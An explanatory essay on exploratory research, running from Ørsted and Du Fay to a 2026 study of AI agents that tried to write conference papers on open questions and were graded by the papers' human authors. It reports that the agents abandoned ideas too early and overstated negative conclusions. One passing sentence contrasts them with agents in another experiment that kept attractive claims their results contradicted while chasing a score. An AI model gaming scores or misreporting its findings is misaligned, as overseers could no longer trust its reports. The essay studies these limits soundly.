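Researchers who share a question may still disagree about what a good answer looks like. In 1820 Hans Christian Ørsted announced that an electric current moves a compass needle. The usual language of attraction and repulsion did not seem to fit this effect, and descriptions of an apparatus with only a battery, a wire and a needle often took half a page. Steinle explains in *Research Practice, Experiment, and Concept Formation* (2016) that testing a hypothesis requires a reliable language in which to state it. Within about 15 months, André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday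 had responded to the discovery with incompatible sets of concepts, and physicists were still debating the resulting theories decades later. Anyone who had made one man's concepts the standard in 1821 would have ruled out the other's. *Challenging Established Concepts* (Steinle 2002) opens with a passage making the general point that the newer a field is, the less well defined its experiments are.

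### Writing down a procedure

Researchers can write exploratory procedures in considerable detail. Elliott describes a 2005 plan for finding out which nanoparticles (particles less than about 100 billionths of a metre across) are toxic. Toxicologists usually measure a dose by its mass, but a smaller mass of nanoparticles can do at least as much harm if its surface area is larger. For example, half the mass in particles a tenth as wide has five times the surface area. The plan therefore lists 15 characteristics to measure, including shape, surface charge and how the material was stored. It also includes testing the particles on many kinds of tissue and exposing animals by several routes.

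One objection is that this isn't exploration, because the researchers know they are looking for toxic effects. Elliott replies that experimenters in Steinle's own examples sometimes knew which effect they wanted and were unsure only about when it would occur. Du Fay's study fits that description.

New instruments make such procedures more practical. A DNA microarray, for example, compares the activity of thousands of genes at once, so biologists don't have to guess beforehand which ones matter. Elliott reports that the philosopher Laura Franklin expects exploratory experiments to become more central to biology for this reason.

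A written procedure still covers only the conditions somebody thought to list, and researchers can rarely try every combination of those. Two settings for each of the 15 characteristics would give 32,768 combinations, before counting tissues or animals. Researchers have to choose which to try, and choose again as results come in.

### Agents with a question and no score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents make such choices. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to a conference but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

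One question was whether a language model's "personas", or stable patterns of behaviour, can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other was how to build a detector that raises an alarm when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes much less accurate on new data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate credits for graphics processors. The authors rejected both papers, scoring the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1 out of 6.

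The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. Their first ideas were also reasonable, and both reviewers said the ideas resembled their own early approaches. But the agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The detector agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the information inside such models offered no advantage for detection. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap".

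Rejecting ideas after one weak test is a poor way to explore. Suppose one of six ideas is right and a quick experiment has a 30 per cent chance of showing that it is right. An agent that drops each idea after one failure will discard the correct idea 70 per cent of the time. Three independent tries per idea would reduce this risk to about 34 per cent and take at most 18 quick experiments.

After settling on an approach, the agents reran experiments and added checks but never started over, although they could have given the question to a fresh copy of the model. Their AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, noticed that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it moved to a narrower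 and duller one.

Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. But Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped attractive claims that their results contradicted, unlike some of the agents working to raise a score in the weak-to-strong experiment.

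To check whether the model or the software around it caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software. This agent found a dataset with real changes in the data, but its experiments were also too small, and it made no novel contribution. It made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

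The evidence comes from only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written what they were grading, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Africa complained that the agent's paper missed the point of his team's, in a side comment that he said he would leave out of a review. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The agents had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. No people attempted the same questions in six days, so the study shows that these agents fell well short of a conference standard, but not how far they were behind people with the same time. The models are no longer the newest, although in Epoch AI's November tests, later models also tended to keep their first attempts.

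The collaborators disagree about why the agents failed. Some blame a lack of creativity, and others blame "epistemic lock-in", meaning the agents stuck to an early conclusion. The good first ideas suggest that the agents could propose hypotheses, but they had no new ideas after the first ones failed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could stop a run at that point and give fresh agents the question, the data and the experimental results, but not the first agent's conclusions. If the fresh agents found better approaches, lock-in would be the more likely fault, and requiring regular restarts could help. If they proposed the same approaches and gave up in the same way, restarts would use up the budget without helping.

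### Rules that make room for exploration

An obvious rule is to reserve a fixed amount of time or money for undirected work. Kirgis and colleagues tried this by forbidding the agents to start writing for 48 hours, but they let a subagent lift the ban if it judged that the agent had explored enough. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. A stricter rule would let someone outside the project decide when exploration should end, and would set money aside for testing the best idea so that an agent couldn't spend everything on first attempts. But a budget fixes only the amount of exploration, and an agent could use all of it on trivial variations. Long, flexible grants seem to work, but for scientists whom a funder has already chosen for their judgment.

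Another proposal is to keep anomalies instead of deleting them. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) gives an example from Thomas Sheppard, who had interned at an industrial diamond company. The company was supposed to throw out batches that looked substandard, but Sheppard kept analysing one odd batch, and its diamonds turned out to be what the company needed. As with Goodyear's rubber, people recognised the value of the accident because they already had a purpose for the material.

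A program could follow a rule for keeping anomalies, such as storing every measurement more than three standard deviations from its predicted value. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 10,000 measurements will produce about 27 such anomalies by chance. Repeating each measurement would eliminate nearly all of those, but a faulty instrument can give the same wrong reading twice. The rule also requires a prediction. Copal's attraction stood out only because Du Fay expected repulsion.

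In 2025 Lila, which runs automated laboratories, hired Stanley to build a team for open-ended search. He recruited people with different backgrounds, one of whom is designing software that might record a language model's earlier ideas and ask it for different ones. Assigning agents different starting points has the same aim and had mixed results in Anthropic's two experiments. It can't help much if every agent abandons its assigned direction after one weak test. Asking for different ideas has the same weakness as novelty search in an open maze, since there may be endless different ideas that lead nowhere.

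Lila has an interest in promoting open-ended search, which it calls "core infrastructure" for what it sells, and its article doesn't compare the approach with ordinary optimisation. Some of the details are still informative because they don't support a pure case against objectives. The team mixes speculative projects with others meant to "pay the bills", and one member says that a grounded goal helps focus the research. The company expects people to keep setting priorities, allocating resources and checking results. It also lists judging how interesting an idea is as an area that still needs research. In Tech Brew's 2025 article *Lila Sciences aims to build AI that thinks outside the box*, Stanley said that solving a given problem is largely separate from "having an interesting idea without knowing what the problem is".

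The remaining proposal is to let experts judge the work afterwards. They can recognise value that nobody described beforehand, but they are slow and inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Experts who have worked on a question may also prefer their own approach to it. Using several judges, including some from outside the project, would reduce these problems but take more of experts' time, so they can review only a small share of what agents produce.

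### What needs a judge

A laboratory can specify much of an exploratory project without describing the result in advance. It can state a question and say who may change it. It can set a budget, list the conditions to vary, require records of failures and anomalies, and name the judges and the date of their review. It can also require any proposed rule to predict new cases, which a program can check.

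Researchers can't fully specify in advance how to judge the value of exploratory research, because the results may change what people think is worth measuring. Someone has to decide whether an anomaly deserves more work, whether a new concept is better than the old one, and whether the original question still matters. Scoring results by how surprising they are and letting agents revise their own objectives can narrow the choices, but in the experiments so far, people still chose the final standard.

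The judge could be an AI. Kirgis and colleagues' AI reviewers found many of the right faults, but listed the serious ones among minor ones, and the agents gave every complaint similar weight. The subagent rejected everything it saw, but all of it was poor, so its record doesn't show that it could recognise good work. A fairer test would give it an unlabelled mixture of strong and weak papers, including the human authors' own. If its rankings matched those of independent experts across many fields, agents could use it to decide when to persist and when to start again.

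Judges are most needed while the concepts are still changing. Once Du Fay had his two classes, anyone with a silk thread could sort a new material, and a machine could now do it thousands of times a day. Experts could likewise save time by choosing a promising result, turning it into predictions and having a program test them, but they would have to remain free to change the test. If Du Fay had been rewarded for confirming his first rule, the trial with copal would have counted as a failure.
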